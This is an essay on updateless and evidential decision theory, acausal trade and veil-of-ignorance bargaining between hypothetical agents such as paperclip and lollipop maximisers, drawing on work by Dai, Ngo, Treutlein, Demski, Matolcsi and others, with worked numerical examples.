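*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) tested conditional sharing with strategies written in ordinary language. In each round, the first player has 60 units and either takes everything or splits it equally with the second. Utility is the natural logarithm of one plus the amount received. A language model read both players' strategies and determined what the first player's strategy required. Each of the nine strategies played every strategy, including itself, in both roles. This resembles A and B's situation,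 because a player choosing a strategy has to consider how it will do both with and without power over the other player.

The strategy that shares with exactly those who would share with it came first with a total of 59.1. Always sharing came eighth with 48.1, and always taking came last with 40.4. Two other language models made the same decision as the first model in 79 and 78 of the 81 pairings, so the ranking doesn't depend on one model's reading.

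The game favoured sharing in other ways, though. A player gained about five times as much from receiving a share as it lost by giving one, whereas in the 90/10 example the ratio is only 1.6. Only one of the other eight strategies would share with a player that always takes, so always taking had little chance to succeed. Glass acknowledges that no strategy is best against every conceivable opponent, because an opponent could always single it out for punishment.

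Conditional sharers also had trouble with one another. When two players each follow the rule "share if and only if the other would share with me", the rule allows them either to both share or to both take. The language model judge chose sharing, which Glass attributes to the judge rather than to the strategies. Some strategies avoid this circularity by using a different test, such as whether copies of the other player would share among themselves. But strategies with different tests can conflict. One of the top three strategies took from players who share with everyone, because they reward takers. Another took from anybody who would exploit a player that shares with everyone. These two strategies took from each other, although both shared with the first-place strategy.

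### Prediction and correlated choice

A and B never meet, and neither can read the other's code. According to the LessWrong wiki's entry on acausal trade, agents trading this way can't use reputation, retaliation or outside enforcement, so they can only rely on predicting each other. They have to predict behavior even in situations that never arise, since when A is strong, it needs to know what B would have done if the coin had landed the other way.

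Such predictions need not be perfect. Suppose that, whichever policy A adopts, B adopts the same one with probability r. Sharing is better for A if

r · 7.07 + (1 − r) · 5.12 > r · 6.32 + (1 − r) · 8.28,

which is true when r exceeds about 0.81. It makes no difference to the arithmetic whether B matches A by predicting it or because the two reason alike.

More generally, A's sharing has to make B's sharing about 62 percentage points more likely. If B is certain to share whatever A does, A should keep everything. The counterfactual mugging, at stakes of $100 and $1,000, required a gap of only ten points. Ngo's worlds also require ten points, so r only has to exceed 0.55. Differences in cost can therefore support a deal between agents who predict each other too poorly for insurance to work.

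The case where two agents reason alike is controversial because neither influences the other. Under *evidential decision theory*, an agent should choose the option it would be happiest to learn it will choose. If A's sharing would be good evidence that B shares, that is a reason for A to share. Under *causal decision theory*, an agent should consider only the expected effects of its act, so the correlation gives A no reason to share.

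In *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, Treutlein (2023) models bargaining among very many agents who are scattered across a large universe and cooperate only through correlations between their choices. He proves that if their choices are independent, even agents who reason evidentially have only the ordinary equilibrium, which in his model means that each serves only its own values.

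If the choices are correlated, an agent also has to consider others who share its values. A's decision to make some lollipops is evidence that other paperclip maximisers will do the same, so that all of them, including A, make fewer paperclips. The deal benefits A only if what it gains from lollipop maximisers exceeds this loss, with both weighted by how common A thinks each kind of agent is.

In Treutlein's model with two kinds of agent and square-root returns, the Nash bargaining solution raises expected utility by 41 per cent when each agent believes that half the others have the opposite values. The gain is about 5 per cent if they believe a quarter do, and under 1 per cent if they believe a tenth do. It falls so quickly because agents who think the other kind is rare give less to it and expect less from it. The gain falls more slowly with logarithmic returns.

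### Contractors who treat their choice as evidence

*Future generations and the evidential veil of ignorance* (Gustafsson and Mogensen, 2025) applies evidential reasoning to people behind a veil of ignorance, starting with a familiar problem about savings. The people behind the veil all belong to one generation but don't know which, and each wants the highest possible standard of living. Earlier generations have either saved for them or not, and nothing they choose now can change that, so it seems they should agree to save nothing.

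The first generation faces an even worse problem. Suppose it can either consume everything and leave no descendants, or save so that a second generation can live much better than the first. If the people behind the veil think their choice *causes* the second generation to exist, they can work out that they must belong to the first, since they already exist, and they will choose not to save.

Gustafsson and Mogensen propose that the people should instead treat their choice as evidence about which principles govern their society. If they choose a principle that requires saving, that is evidence that earlier generations saved too. They also can no longer conclude that they belong to the first generation, because choosing to save gives them reason to think that a second generation exists and that they might be in it. This gives even purely self-interested people a reason to save.

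The same reasoning would lead A to share, and the people behind the veil know what they want and are ignorant only of their place in time. But Gustafsson and Mogensen stipulate full compliance, so everyone in every generation follows the chosen principle. In effect, they set r equal to 1, which they can do because they are describing ideal justice. A has to estimate how closely B's policy matches its own.

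Evidential reasoning also doesn't determine how much to save. In one of their examples, the first generation has a well-being of 5 if it doesn't save. If it saves, its well-being drops to 1, and there is an even chance that a second generation of the same size will exist, with a well-being of 13. There are three ways to work out the prospects of somebody who doesn't know which generation they belong to:

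- Treating the two generations as equally likely, whatever the chance that the second will exist, gives (1 + 13)/2 = 7, so saving is better.
- Treating the three possible positions as equally likely gives (1 + 13 + 1)/3 = 5, so the options are equally good.
- Averaging within each outcome, and then over the two outcomes, gives (7 + 1)/2 = 4, so not saving is better.

Gustafsson and Mogensen favour averaging within outcomes first. They show that in a series of choices, either of the other methods can lead people to follow one plan when another would have been better for everyone, whatever happened.

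### A trade between moral views

In 2014 Wei Dai imagined two people who are unsure how much computation the universe can support. They give a 50% chance each to 10¹²⁰ operations and to at least 3^^^3, a tower of exponents containing more than seven trillion 3s. Tom is a total utilitarian who cares about the distant future almost as much as the present. Eve is an egoist who cares mainly about the near future. They agree that if the universe is small, Tom will give Eve everything he owns, $1 million, and if it is vast, Eve will give Tom $100,000. Both sides of such a deal can also belong to one person.

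Tom is happy with these seemingly lopsided terms because he has much more at stake in the vast universe. An extra $100,000 there is worth more to him than $1 million in the small one. As in the worlds L and P, each party gains by moving resources to the outcome where it values them most.

Dai then applied the deal to the competing moral theories within a single person. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord had proposed that a person who is unsure which moral theory is right should imagine a parliament. Each theory sends delegates in proportion to its probability, the delegates bargain and vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. Some delegates care intensely about *astronomical waste*, the value lost when the universe's resources go unused. Dai realised that these delegates would have made Tom's trade. When there still seemed to be a good chance of unlimited computation, they would have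 given up their votes in small universes for more votes in vast ones.

By 2014, the best guess was that the universe could support only a finite amount of computation, about 10¹²⁰ operations. If the delegates had made the deal, those who care little about astronomical waste would have controlled Dai's parliament by then. Yet Dai still cared about astronomical waste. He asked whether he should act as if the delegates had traded, as an updateless agent would, and whether the delegates should start making such trades about whatever remains uncertain.

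He didn't answer either question. In the discussion that followed, he said he knew of no specific argument against acting on the deal, but the conclusion was counterintuitive and updateless decision theory might be wrong or might not apply to humans. But a person who rejects such trades may end up choosing an option that all their moral theories rank below another. In a later post, *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Dai repeated the argument and granted that a total utilitarian might have various reasons not to accept it.

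The prisoner's dilemma is less of a threat here than between A and B, because one person would carry out both sides of the deal, though that person might be unable to. A commenter on Dai's post objected that, in a vast universe, Eve's side would have to give up more of the person's comfort for the distant future. People may not be capable of this, since huge sacrifices can leave them less able to work productively for years. If the egoistic side could never have made that sacrifice, the utilitarian side got nothing for its promise and owes nothing in the small universe.

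The commenter also doubted that the deal was necessary. Even without one, a philanthropist who learns that the universe is vast has a reason to spend more on the distant future, since the opportunities there are more valuable, and a reason to spend less if the universe turns out to be small. This is true of a philanthropist who compares the value of projects directly, but it is less clear for someone who follows the parliament, where each theory's seats depend on its probability. Learning the size of the universe doesn't make total utilitarianism less likely to be correct, so without a deal its delegates would keep all their votes.

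## Does being updateless make an agent impartial between its own values and others'?

The formula for an updateless agent contains a single utility function, U, which the agent applies to every state of the world. The agent sets aside what it has learned about which state it is in, but keeps U. A paperclip maximiser that sets aside its circumstances still wants only paperclips. It may therefore accept deals that protect it if it turns out to be weak, but it has no reason to follow Harsanyi's rule, which would also give weight to another agent's desire for lollipops.

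Insurance and impartiality can lead to the same policy in the 90/10 example, which makes them easy to confuse. They lead to different policies if we remove the coin, so that both agents' priors assign probability 1 to A controlling 90 units and B controlling 10.

| | A's utility | B's utility | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A keeps its 90 units | 9.49 | 3.16 | 6.32 |
| A spends 40 units on lollipops | 7.07 | 7.07 | 7.07 |

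A loses 2.42 by sharing, and there is no state in which A is weak and gets something back, so an updateless A keeps everything. With equal identity weights and this scale, Harsanyi's rule still recommends an even split because that gives the higher average utility.

The averages of 6.32 and 7.07 also appeared in the version with the coin, but there they were averages of A's own utility over heads and tails, and here they are averages of utility over A and B. A's utility function gives it a reason to care only about the average of its own utility.

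Agents that follow updateless decision theory (UDT) can cooperate without caring about one another. In the discussion under Dai's *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), one commenter suggested that agents who cooperate with their own kind in a prisoner's dilemma could be described as caring about the whole group. The reply was that such an agent would attack and take over another of its kind if doing so had no bad consequences for itself. It might hold back because its decision is correlated with those of other agents that could attack it, but that reason doesn't involve caring about the victim.

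### Trade before existence

Armstrong explicitly excludes impartiality in the introduction to his series on acausal trade. His model has N rooms whose agents never interact. The agents in room i exist with probability pᵢ and want to maximise uᵢ, though they may accept a lower uᵢ to raise the utility of agents elsewhere. He stipulates that an agent that maximises uᵢ has no responsibility to increase uⱼ just because it could have been a uⱼ maximiser. Nor does it have this responsibility just because uⱼ maximisers exist somewhere, unless uᵢ rises in return.

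He presents this as a simplifying assumption and warns that dropping it could radically change acausal trade, perhaps reducing it to maximising "a universal prior utility function". He doesn't construct that function, but a natural candidate is the weighted sum that agents would maximise behind a veil over values. If all agents share a prior and a utility scale, they maximise the same sum.

They would then have nothing to trade. In the 90/10 example with the coin, each agent did better by keeping its units, whatever the other did. But suppose A maximises the average of both agents' utilities. Sharing by A raises that average from 6.70 to 7.07 if B shares, and from 6.32 to 6.70 if B keeps, so A shares without having to predict B. This assumption removes the prisoner's dilemma, so it matters a great deal whether it follows from updatelessness or has to be added separately.

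### Can an agent forget who it is and still know what it wants?

In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, Ngo questions why an agent that forgets so much should remember its values. In UDT2, a later version of updateless decision theory, an agent goes back to an earlier state of knowledge before making a decision. It briefly searches for the policy that maximises its utility function, then does whatever that policy prescribes for its present situation. In that earlier state, the agent knows much less but has the same utility function. Ngo finds this suspicious, and asks how an agent that has gone back so far that it doesn't know who or where it is can be supposed to know what it cares about.

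How much this question matters for an agent depends on where its values came from. People acquire many of their values through experience, so a person who forgot all their experiences would presumably lose some of their values. If a designer wrote the goal of making paperclips into a machine's code before the machine observed anything, the machine could forget every observation and still have the goal.

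Ngo proposes three ways for an agent to forget its values and still choose a policy, though he says he hasn't thought about this very much.

#### Making the utility function an input

Ngo first proposes a policy that assigns an action to each pair of observation and utility function, not to each observation alone. An agent choosing such a policy no longer has its own utility function to maximise, so it looks for the policy that does best by the utility functions it expects to have across a wide range of situations.

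This requires a probability for each utility function and a common scale for comparing them. Ngo himself objects that the agent would have to combine different agents' utilities, and there is no canonical way to do that. If someone supplies the scale and each party's position is equally likely, the agent can arrive at Harsanyi's rule. If the probabilities are unequal, it gets a weighted version of that rule.

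But even with a scale and equal probabilities, not knowing one's values isn't enough to make an agent impartial. Suppose a coin toss determines whether a solitary agent will want paperclips or lollipops, and it will have 100 units of resources either way. If it always makes whatever it turns out to want, its utility is √100, or 10. If it always splits the units equally between the two goods, its utility is only √50, or about 7.07. Before the toss, it therefore chooses to serve whichever values it ends up with, because splitting would use half the resources on something nobody wants.

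The calculation changes if A and B both exist and the chooser could turn out to be either, because what A does for B then affects someone the chooser might be. The two reasons that Armstrong excludes differ in the same way, since an agent could have wanted lollipops even if no lollipop maximiser exists.

#### Choosing a rule for learning values

Ngo next suggests that the agent could also choose a value-learning rule, V, which takes everything an agent knows in a given situation and returns a utility function. V would have to put the different utility functions on a common scale. The agent would look for the combination of policy and rule that gives the highest expected utility, as measured by V itself.

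Ngo later added a note saying this doesn't work. He doesn't spell out the reason, but one problem is that the agent would be choosing the standard for judging its own choice. It could pick a rule that assigns a utility of a million to every outcome. That rule would score higher than any rule that assigned less, and every policy would then be equally good.

Someone could prevent this by fixing V in advance, but they would have to decide how much satisfying a paperclip maximiser counts compared with satisfying a lollipop maximiser. The agent would follow Harsanyi's rule only if that person chose a suitable scale and the prior made each position equally likely, so the impartiality would come from the scale and the prior.

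#### Returning to earlier preferences

Ngo ultimately proposes that the agent go back to an earlier set of preferences as well as an earlier state of knowledge. The earlier preferences would include some about how its values should develop. The agent would then choose the policy and the value-learning rule that are best by these preferences.

This avoids the problem of the common scale, because a single utility function ranks all the options again. But it means an earlier self could tell the agent to change what it wants. Ngo admits this seems strange, but he isn't sure it is any stranger than an earlier self telling the agent to change its policy, and the agent's present values also came from some process.

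Whether the agent is impartial depends on its earlier preferences. If A also wanted paperclips earlier, it will keep making them. If A wanted everyone's values to count equally, it will follow Harsanyi's rule, but only because it was already impartial. It is also unclear how far back the agent should go. Its earlier preferences must have come from somewhere too, and an agent that went back far enough would have no preferences to choose by.

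Ngo thinks the change would bring updateless decision theory closer to being an ethical theory, but he doesn't conclude that this version is useful. His main conclusion is that he has become suspicious of the whole idea of going back to an ignorant agent and letting it make commitments.

Ngo later compares a commitment to a part of the mind that still influences decisions but no longer learns, and suggests, somewhat provocatively, that trauma is evolution's way of implementing updatelessness. Someone who gets very angry when mistreated in a certain way is harder to mistreat that way. But someone whom society traumatised into conformity as a child may keep obeying after they have better options. Ngo says updateless commitments have a similar drawback, because agents make them too early to work out better alternatives. The same worry applies to letting an agent's earliest preferences govern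 its later ones.

### Preserving values or learning them

One commenter replied to Ngo that updatelessness was meant to preserve preferences. When people developed UDT2, they assumed that an agent's preferences never change and are separate from its knowledge. An agent that goes back to an earlier state of knowledge keeps acting for the sake of outcomes it has since ruled out. If its utility function has changed in the meantime, the commenter said, the theory treats the new one as a bug and ignores it.

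On this interpretation, an agent that originally wanted lollipops but now wants paperclips should keep pursuing lollipops. That makes it loyal to its original values, which is different from being impartial between its own values and other agents'.

Ngo agreed that this was the historical assumption, but he thinks it is misleading to imagine that an agent has its prior and utility function from the beginning. The commenter called the assumption a simplification, and said that writers on the theory had usually left out agents who don't know their own preferences. They left open how to extend the standard theory to agents whose values develop.

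Another commenter thought the theory could already handle such agents. An agent could maximise a quantity called U and treat information about U as one more observation, like a number it sees in the corner of its eye. Dogs and apples would matter only as ways of getting U, and the agent could discover that one provides more U than the other.

Ngo replied that nobody observes such a number. An agent has to infer its values from experience and needs a rule like V to do so. The commenter accepted this, but pointed out that once somebody has specified V, the agent can treat its outputs as observations and apply the ordinary theory. The commenter also thought this described well only values that are already rigid. Real agents build up their values gradually, while their concepts and ways of planning are also changing.

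Treating values as observations lets an agent be uncertain about what it wants, but doesn't make it impartial. The solitary agent above could observe that it wants paperclips and then make nothing else. To give lollipops any weight after that observation, it would need a policy that links what it does when it wants paperclips to what it does when it wants lollipops, and a reason to adopt that policy.

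### Values that are cheap to satisfy

The same commenter warned that an agent maximising an unknown U would be open to exploitation by versions of itself in other possible worlds that care a lot about things that are easy to get. For example, in a variant of the counterfactual mugging, an agent is equally likely to want paperclips or lollipops, and it could make at most 10 paperclips or a million lollipops. If it wants paperclips, Omega asks it to give up all 10. If it wants lollipops, Omega gives it 1,000 extra, but only if Omega predicts that it would have given up the paperclips.

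If every object has a utility of 1, the policy of paying has an expected value of

½ · 1,000 − ½ · 10 = +495.

The agent therefore gives up every paperclip it could have made, in exchange for lollipops that it would have received if it had wanted something else. But suppose we rescale the utilities so that the most the agent could make by itself has a utility of 1 in either case. The extra lollipops are then worth only 0.001, and the expected value of paying is

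½ · 0.001 − ½ · 1 = −0.4995.

Whether the agent should pay depends entirely on the scale, which updateless decision theory doesn't provide.

Ngo was not troubled by the mere fact that an agent would sometimes pay in such cases. He introduced the worlds L and P to show that the ordinary theory already requires agents with fixed values to give up their resources. He considered this basically equivalent to being exploited by worlds where the agent cares about easy things.

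However, in the worlds L and P, a paperclip maximiser gives up paperclips in one world because it expects to get more of them in the other. In the variant with Omega, paying doesn't lead to more paperclips in any possible state, so an agent that has always wanted paperclips can accept the first deal and reject the second.

Ngo also set a limit on what an agent should accept. Suppose a pain maximiser says that pain has turned out to be much easier to create than pleasure, and asks for all the agent's resources. Ngo thinks it would be crazy to agree, just as it would be crazy to pay somebody because of what they would have done in a world where 1 + 1 = 3. He said that being willing to pay in some cases doesn't commit an agent to paying in all of them.

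The commenter asked how Ngo's proposal avoided this, since an agent that purely maximises expected value will take any such bet if it thinks the relevant possibility is likely enough. The agent could resolve never to hold extreme beliefs, but the commenter thought this would only hide the problem in how the agent forms its beliefs.

Ngo didn't provide a general rule for accepting the lollipop maximiser and rejecting the pain maximiser. His third proposal could give the right answer if the agent's earlier preferences already condemned pain. An agent could also give the pain maximiser's values an identity weight of zero. Both are sensible ways to avoid a terrible result, but they require the agent to judge values before deciding whether to count them, which an impartial observer with an equal chance of being each party can't do.

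### The sealed envelope

During the exchange about preserving preferences, Ngo mentioned one exception to the usual practice of forgetting facts and keeping values. Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, had briefly suggested that an updateless agent could go back to being "mostly ignorant about the content of my values". Ngo describes this as an option for the theory, not a consequence of it. The word "mostly" matters because an agent that had forgotten everything it cared about would still need some aim, such as satisfying whatever values it turns out to have.

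A comment on Dai's post describes what such a position might look like. An agent has just woken up and hasn't observed anything about the world. Its utility function is in a sealed envelope. It can open the envelope now, or it can first commit to cooperating with every other agent that is ever in the same situation and understands the choice. The commenter expects such wide cooperation to increase total utility, and therefore each agent's expected utility (leaving aside the difficult question of how agents should reason about their own existence). For example, an agent that had made the commitment would not kill a sleeping agent to steal five dollars.

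The agents can rule out that murder without a sealed envelope. If both know they want money and to stay alive, but not which of them will be asleep, they already have a reason to agree not to kill each other. The envelope makes a difference when it is certain from the start which agent will be strong. If A is certain to control 90 units and B only 10, A has nothing to gain by sharing once it knows it is A. Before opening an envelope that is equally likely to make it A or B, the same agent would gain 0.75 in expected utility from a commitment to share.

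The agent can make that calculation only if it already wants to satisfy whatever utility function is in the envelope and can compare satisfying one with satisfying another. An agent that starts out this way has a real opportunity to commit itself, but a machine that has wanted paperclips from the beginning has never had one. Armstrong makes this objection to insurance against never having existed.

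### Values that refer to oneself

Dai's post identifies another assumption the theory makes about values. Some values are *indexical*, meaning they refer to the agent who holds them or to that agent's place or time. Wanting money for oneself is an example, whereas wanting there to be more paperclips is not. Dai says indexical values are not *reflectively consistent*, which roughly means that an agent that had them and could redesign itself would choose to change them.

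Suppose a selfish agent knows that somebody will copy it tomorrow, and that it is equally likely to end up as either copy. The first copy will choose between $10 for itself and $100 for the second copy. Today, the agent wants the first copy to choose the $100, since that gives the agent an expected $50 instead of $5. Tomorrow, the first copy will know which one it is and take the $10. If the agent could rewrite its values today, it would make the copies care about each other.

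One commenter on Dai's post argued that it always makes sense for an agent to commit to caring about its copies, so not doing so is a failure of rationality. The commenter compared the problem to hyperbolic discounting, a form of impatience that makes people's preferences reverse over time. Someone might prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but then choose the $100 once it is available immediately. In both cases, versions of one agent disagree about what to value, and the commenter thought rational agents should be able to settle the disagreement by negotiating with themselves.

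Updateless decision theory avoids the problem by assuming that agents have no indexical values. Its utility function assigns a number to each way the whole world could turn out. A complete description of the world can specify that the copy in the green room has $10 and the copy in the red room has nothing, but it doesn't specify which copy is "me". An agent can therefore prefer that the copy in the green room gets the money, but it can't have the ordinary selfish preference for getting the money itself, whichever copy it is.

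Dai notes that humans do seem to have indexical values, and asks what they should do about it. A commenter wondered whether an agent could always favour the original over its copies, which would preserve a kind of selfishness. The reply was that it may not always be clear which one is the original.

Selfish agents are also the easiest to make impartial by having them forget who they are. If a person wants money for themselves and doesn't know which of two people they are, they have to consider how much money each person would get. If they were equally likely to be either person, they would choose the option with the highest average value by their own tastes, like the observer in Vickrey's version of the veil. A paperclip maximiser has no such reason to consider both positions, because it values a paperclip equally whoever it turns out to be.

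Removing an agent's indexical values can make it impartial between its copies, since the copies then share one utility function. But A and B never had indexical values to remove, so their utility functions still differ, with one wanting paperclips and the other lollipops.

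## Which prior defines the veil?

A chooser behind a veil over values needs identity weights before it can rank any policies. Suppose it gives probability p to turning out to be A, who wants paperclips, and 1 − p to turning out to be B, who wants lollipops. As in the original example, there are 100 units to divide and both goods cost the same. If x units go into paperclips and y into lollipops, the chooser maximises

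p√x + (1 − p)√y.

At the best division, moving a little from one good to the other makes no difference, so p/√x = (1 − p)/√y. This gives

x/y = (p/(1 − p))².

| Probability of being A | Units for paperclips / lollipops |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50 / 50 |
| 0.6 | 69 / 31 |
| 0.75 | 90 / 10 |
| 0.9 | 99 / 1 |

Raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 moves 19 units from B to A. The division is this sensitive because returns diminish fairly slowly under square-root utility. With logarithmic utility, each good's share of the units equals its weight, so p = 0.9 gives a 90/10 split. With linear utility, all the units go to A as soon as p exceeds 0.5.

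Solving the formula for p shows that any division of the 100 units, with x for A and y for B, is the best one for a chooser with p = √x/(√x + √y). If A is certain to control 90 units and wants to keep them all, it can describe this as what a chooser behind the veil would pick with p = 0.75.

### Efficiency doesn't select a prior

The same is true well beyond this example. The set of utility pairs that two agents could reach is convex if every point on the straight line between any two pairs in the set is also in the set. Diminishing returns make the set convex here, and agents who can toss coins to choose between outcomes can always make it convex. If the set is convex, every Pareto-optimal outcome maximises some weighted sum of the agents' utilities.

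The reason is geometric. In the example, the best attainable pairs of utilities form a quarter circle, because the squares of the two utilities add up to 100. The tangent line at any point on this curve has the whole attainable set on one side, and its slope gives the weights. The argument works for any number of agents, although an agent that gets nothing may need a weight of zero.

Efficiency therefore can't determine the weights, and the claim that updateless agents will settle on a fair division needs a separate argument for one set of them. (The weights could themselves come out of a bargain, but then the veil no longer explains the terms.)

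### Four sources of identity weights

Suppose nine agents want paperclips and one wants lollipops, with 100 units between them. The nine are copies of A and share one utility function.

**Equal weight for each party.** If parties are sets of values, there are two of them, and each gets a weight of 0.5. The principle of insufficient reason supports this if nothing makes one set of values more likely than the other. Equal weighting also protects small groups, because no party can gain by increasing its numbers. B gets half the resources despite being outnumbered nine to one.

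But someone has to decide what counts as one party. If some lollipop makers care only about red lollipops and others only about green ones, there are three parties with a third of the weight each. The best division is then 33 units for each good, so lollipops get 67 units in total, up from 50.

Giving **equal weight to each agent** means that a chooser who could be any of the ten has a 90 per cent chance of being a copy of A, so paperclips get 99 units. This is closer to Harsanyi's formula, which gives each member of society a weight of 1/n. It favours more numerous parties, and if new copies count too, it gives every party a reason to use resources to copy itself.

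It also assumes that nine identical agents matter nine times as much as one. David Matolcsi's *Probabilities are not the right concept* (2026) shows how this kind of assumption can affect a probability, using the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers wake a sleeper once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and erase her memory of each waking. At each waking, she chooses between a chocolate if the coin landed heads and a fixed chance of a chocolate, drawn independently each time. If two forgotten chocolates are twice as good as one, she should be indifferent when that chance is 1/3. If the second adds nothing, she should be indifferent at about 0.38. Matolcsi's own view lies between the two.

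The effect on A and B could be much larger. A chooser who thought nine identical copies mattered no more than one would return to weights of 0.5, changing the division from 99/1 back to 50/50.

Equal weights are impossible when there are infinitely many possibilities, because the probabilities have to add up to 1. *Solomonoff induction* solves this by treating each hypothesis as a computer program and giving more weight to simpler hypotheses, meaning those with shorter programs. In the usual version, each extra bit of length halves a program's weight. This also fits the intuition that the sun will probably keep rising, since a program that made an exception for next June would have to be longer.

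Parties that are easy to describe gain. If the program for a lollipop maker were one bit shorter than the program for a paperclip maker, B would have twice A's weight and lollipops would get 80 units. A difference of ten bits would make the ratio of units about a million to one.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, and almost anything has a short description in some language. Defenders of the method reply that the choice of language changes probabilities only by a limited factor, which enough evidence will outweigh. That is true for an ordinary learner, but an updateless agent never revises its identity weights, so an arbitrary advantage of ten bits would last forever.

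Parties could also try to make themselves easier to describe. In *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* (2026), Matolcsi considers civilisations that compete to build the largest obelisk, because "the civilisation with the largest obelisk" is a short description. He would give such tricks no weight, though he admits that this isn't mathematically elegant.

**The agent's own earlier credence.** An updateless agent maximises expected utility by its own prior, so its earlier credence is the only candidate that follows directly from how it makes decisions. If A once thought it had a 75 per cent chance of wanting paperclips, it should use that figure as p. This choice benefits parties whose values the agent seriously thought it might come to have. If somebody built A to want paperclips from the beginning, p is 1 and B gets nothing.

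| Source of the weights | Weight on paperclips | Units for paperclips / lollipops |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for each party | 0.5 | 50 / 50 |
| Equal for each agent | 0.9 | 99 / 1 |
| Simplicity, with lollipop makers one bit shorter | 0.33 | 20 / 80 |
| Earlier credence of 0.75 | 0.75 | 90 / 10 |
| Paperclips wanted from the beginning | 1 | 100 / 0 |

An agent that could choose among these priors would need a standard to judge them by. If the standard is how many paperclips it can expect, it will choose the last row. Equal weights are the most natural choice for an agent that already wants to be fair. An agent whose earlier credence really was 0.5 doesn't have to choose, but two agents with different histories will generally have different credences and so recommend different divisions.

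### Probabilities as degrees of caring

An updateless agent uses its prior to weigh outcomes that it already knows didn't happen. It may therefore make sense to ask who gains from the probabilities in that prior, even though we normally think of probabilities as beliefs, and a belief shouldn't depend on who benefits from it.

Wei Dai, in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), considers four interpretations of the weights that an agent gives to possible worlds:

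- Only one world is real, and the weights are beliefs about which one it is.
- All the worlds are real, and the weights are beliefs about which one the agent is in.
- Some worlds are more real than others, and the weights measure how real they are.
- All the worlds are real, and the weights measure how much the agent cares about each.

Dai's main worry about all four is that the weights seem arbitrary. A prior is supposed to represent the agent's state before it has observed anything, yet any particular prior already contains information, such as which programming language to use when measuring a hypothesis's simplicity. He leans towards the last interpretation because arbitrariness is least of a problem there. People don't have to justify caring about one thing more than another the way they have to justify a belief.

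This interpretation is mathematically possible because a decision depends only on the product of probability and utility. An agent that thinks two worlds are equally likely, but counts everything in the first nine times as heavily, will make the same choices as an agent that thinks the first is 90 per cent likely.

Commenters on Dai's post objected that if the weights are up to us, we might as well adopt a "wishful thinking" prior under which everything turns out well. The reply was that people don't care only about worlds where they get what they want, just as they don't give every outcome infinite utility. Even someone convinced that all possible worlds were real presumably wouldn't spend all their money on lottery tickets. Another worry is that beliefs could never be wrong if they only express what a person cares about. Scott Garrabrant, who shares the caring interpretation, argues in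 *Terminal and Instrumental Beliefs* that this doesn't follow.

Matolcsi develops this idea by dividing his concern among many distributions, each of which spreads weight over possible worlds and moments. One distribution, for example, might cover every point in space and time, with less weight on later times. The value he can get from each distribution is capped at its weight, so a possibility doesn't gain influence just by being larger. If he learns that space contains a hundred times as many stars as he thought, a distribution with a weight of 2 per cent keeps that weight.

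Evidence still matters to such an agent because it shows where the agent can make a difference. Matolcsi says he gives only about 0.1 per cent of his basic concern to worlds governed by mathematically simple laws. He also cares about dramatic and beautiful worlds. But the world he observes looks simple, so it's hard to see how his actions would affect a world full of dragons. Using numbers he admits are made up, he estimates that about 99 per cent of his influence on what he cares about comes from worlds with broadly natural laws.

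The caring interpretation makes it harder to derive fairness from the veil. If identity weights measure concern, then giving A and B equal weights just means caring equally about whether each gets what it wants, and a paperclip maximiser doesn't care equally about that. This is a stronger version of Mongin's complaint that assuming equal chances can presuppose the impartiality that the argument is supposed to prove.

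One doesn't have to interpret every probability as a degree of caring. Any agent's odds for a coin toss have to fit the record of other tosses. No similar record shows how often an agent turns out to be a paperclip maker instead of a lollipop maker, so the caring interpretation is most plausible for identity weights.

### How far back should the agent go?

The prior also depends on how much knowledge the agent sets aside. It could ignore only its strength, or its values as well, or even which kinds of agent and world are possible.

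There may be no natural place to stop when looking for an earlier prior. Matolcsi points out that a preference for simple hypotheses appeals to people who have already seen physics succeed, so it isn't really a prior from before all evidence. Dai makes a similar point about priors that people might inherit through their genes. If those priors are trustworthy, evolution must have been doing something like updating on evidence, so the real starting point came before evolution.

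#### The same coin every week

Abram Demski argues in *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* that an agent can be updateless about too much. In his variant of the counterfactual mugging, Omega tosses a coin once, the agent loses, and Omega returns every week to ask for $100. If the agent had won, Omega would have paid it $10,000 for every week in which Omega predicted that the agent would pay after losing.

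Agreeing to pay in any given week is worth $4,950 under the prior, as in Nesov's original puzzle. That figure doesn't change from week to week, so the updateless agent pays forever, assuming, as Demski does, that money has linear utility and the agent can afford the payments. Demski suspects that by the hundredth week, many readers would feel foolish for giving up so much for a world that never existed. He suggests that anyone who would still pay imagine the same puzzle with a digit of pi in place of the coin.

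Demski later acknowledged that the example mainly persuades people who already doubt that the agent should keep paying. Dai said in the discussion that paying every week seemed fine to him. Another commenter saw little difference between this case and a single mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment.

#### Lizard World

In Demski's other example, which is harder to dismiss, an agent's prior gave it a 50 per cent chance of ending up in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards admire updateful behaviour and will richly reward an agent whose policy is to act updatefully everywhere outside Lizard World. The agent knows it is on Earth, but its policy there affects how well it would have done in Lizard World, so it refuses to pay Omega if the lizards' reward is large enough.

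The probability of Lizard World can be much lower than that. Even if it is one in a million, refusing is better than paying in a single mugging worth $4,950, as long as the lizards offer more than about $5 billion. Evidence that lizards don't exist doesn't change this, because the agent keeps the weights in its prior.

This is a problem for any agent that has to learn about the world. It needs a broad prior, since it can't learn that a hypothesis is true if it initially gave that hypothesis zero probability. But a broad prior contains many strange possibilities, and some of them may include rewards or punishments for what the agent does in others. Demski concludes that we can't assume an updateless agent will pay Omega. It will pay only if nothing else in its prior gives it a stronger reason to refuse.

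The same could happen to a bargain. Suppose the prior gives A and B weights of 0.45 each and gives 0.1 to a third party, C, that wants buttons, but C turns out never to have existed. If C's values count buttons wherever they are made, agents maximizing the weighted sum will keep setting aside about 2.4 of the 100 units for buttons as long as they follow that prior.

Dai objected in the discussion that updateful agents have this problem too. Such an agent might be convinced that a god will reward it after death for never eating apples, and so avoid apples all its life. Reasonable priors would give such gods little probability for either kind of agent. Demski replied that an updateful agent has more ways to recover, because evidence can lower the god's probability and feedback can correct the agent's expectations. Another commenter suggested that worlds that reward an action might be balanced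 by worlds that punish it. Demski conceded that he had overstated how often the problem would arise, though he doubted that everything cancels out.

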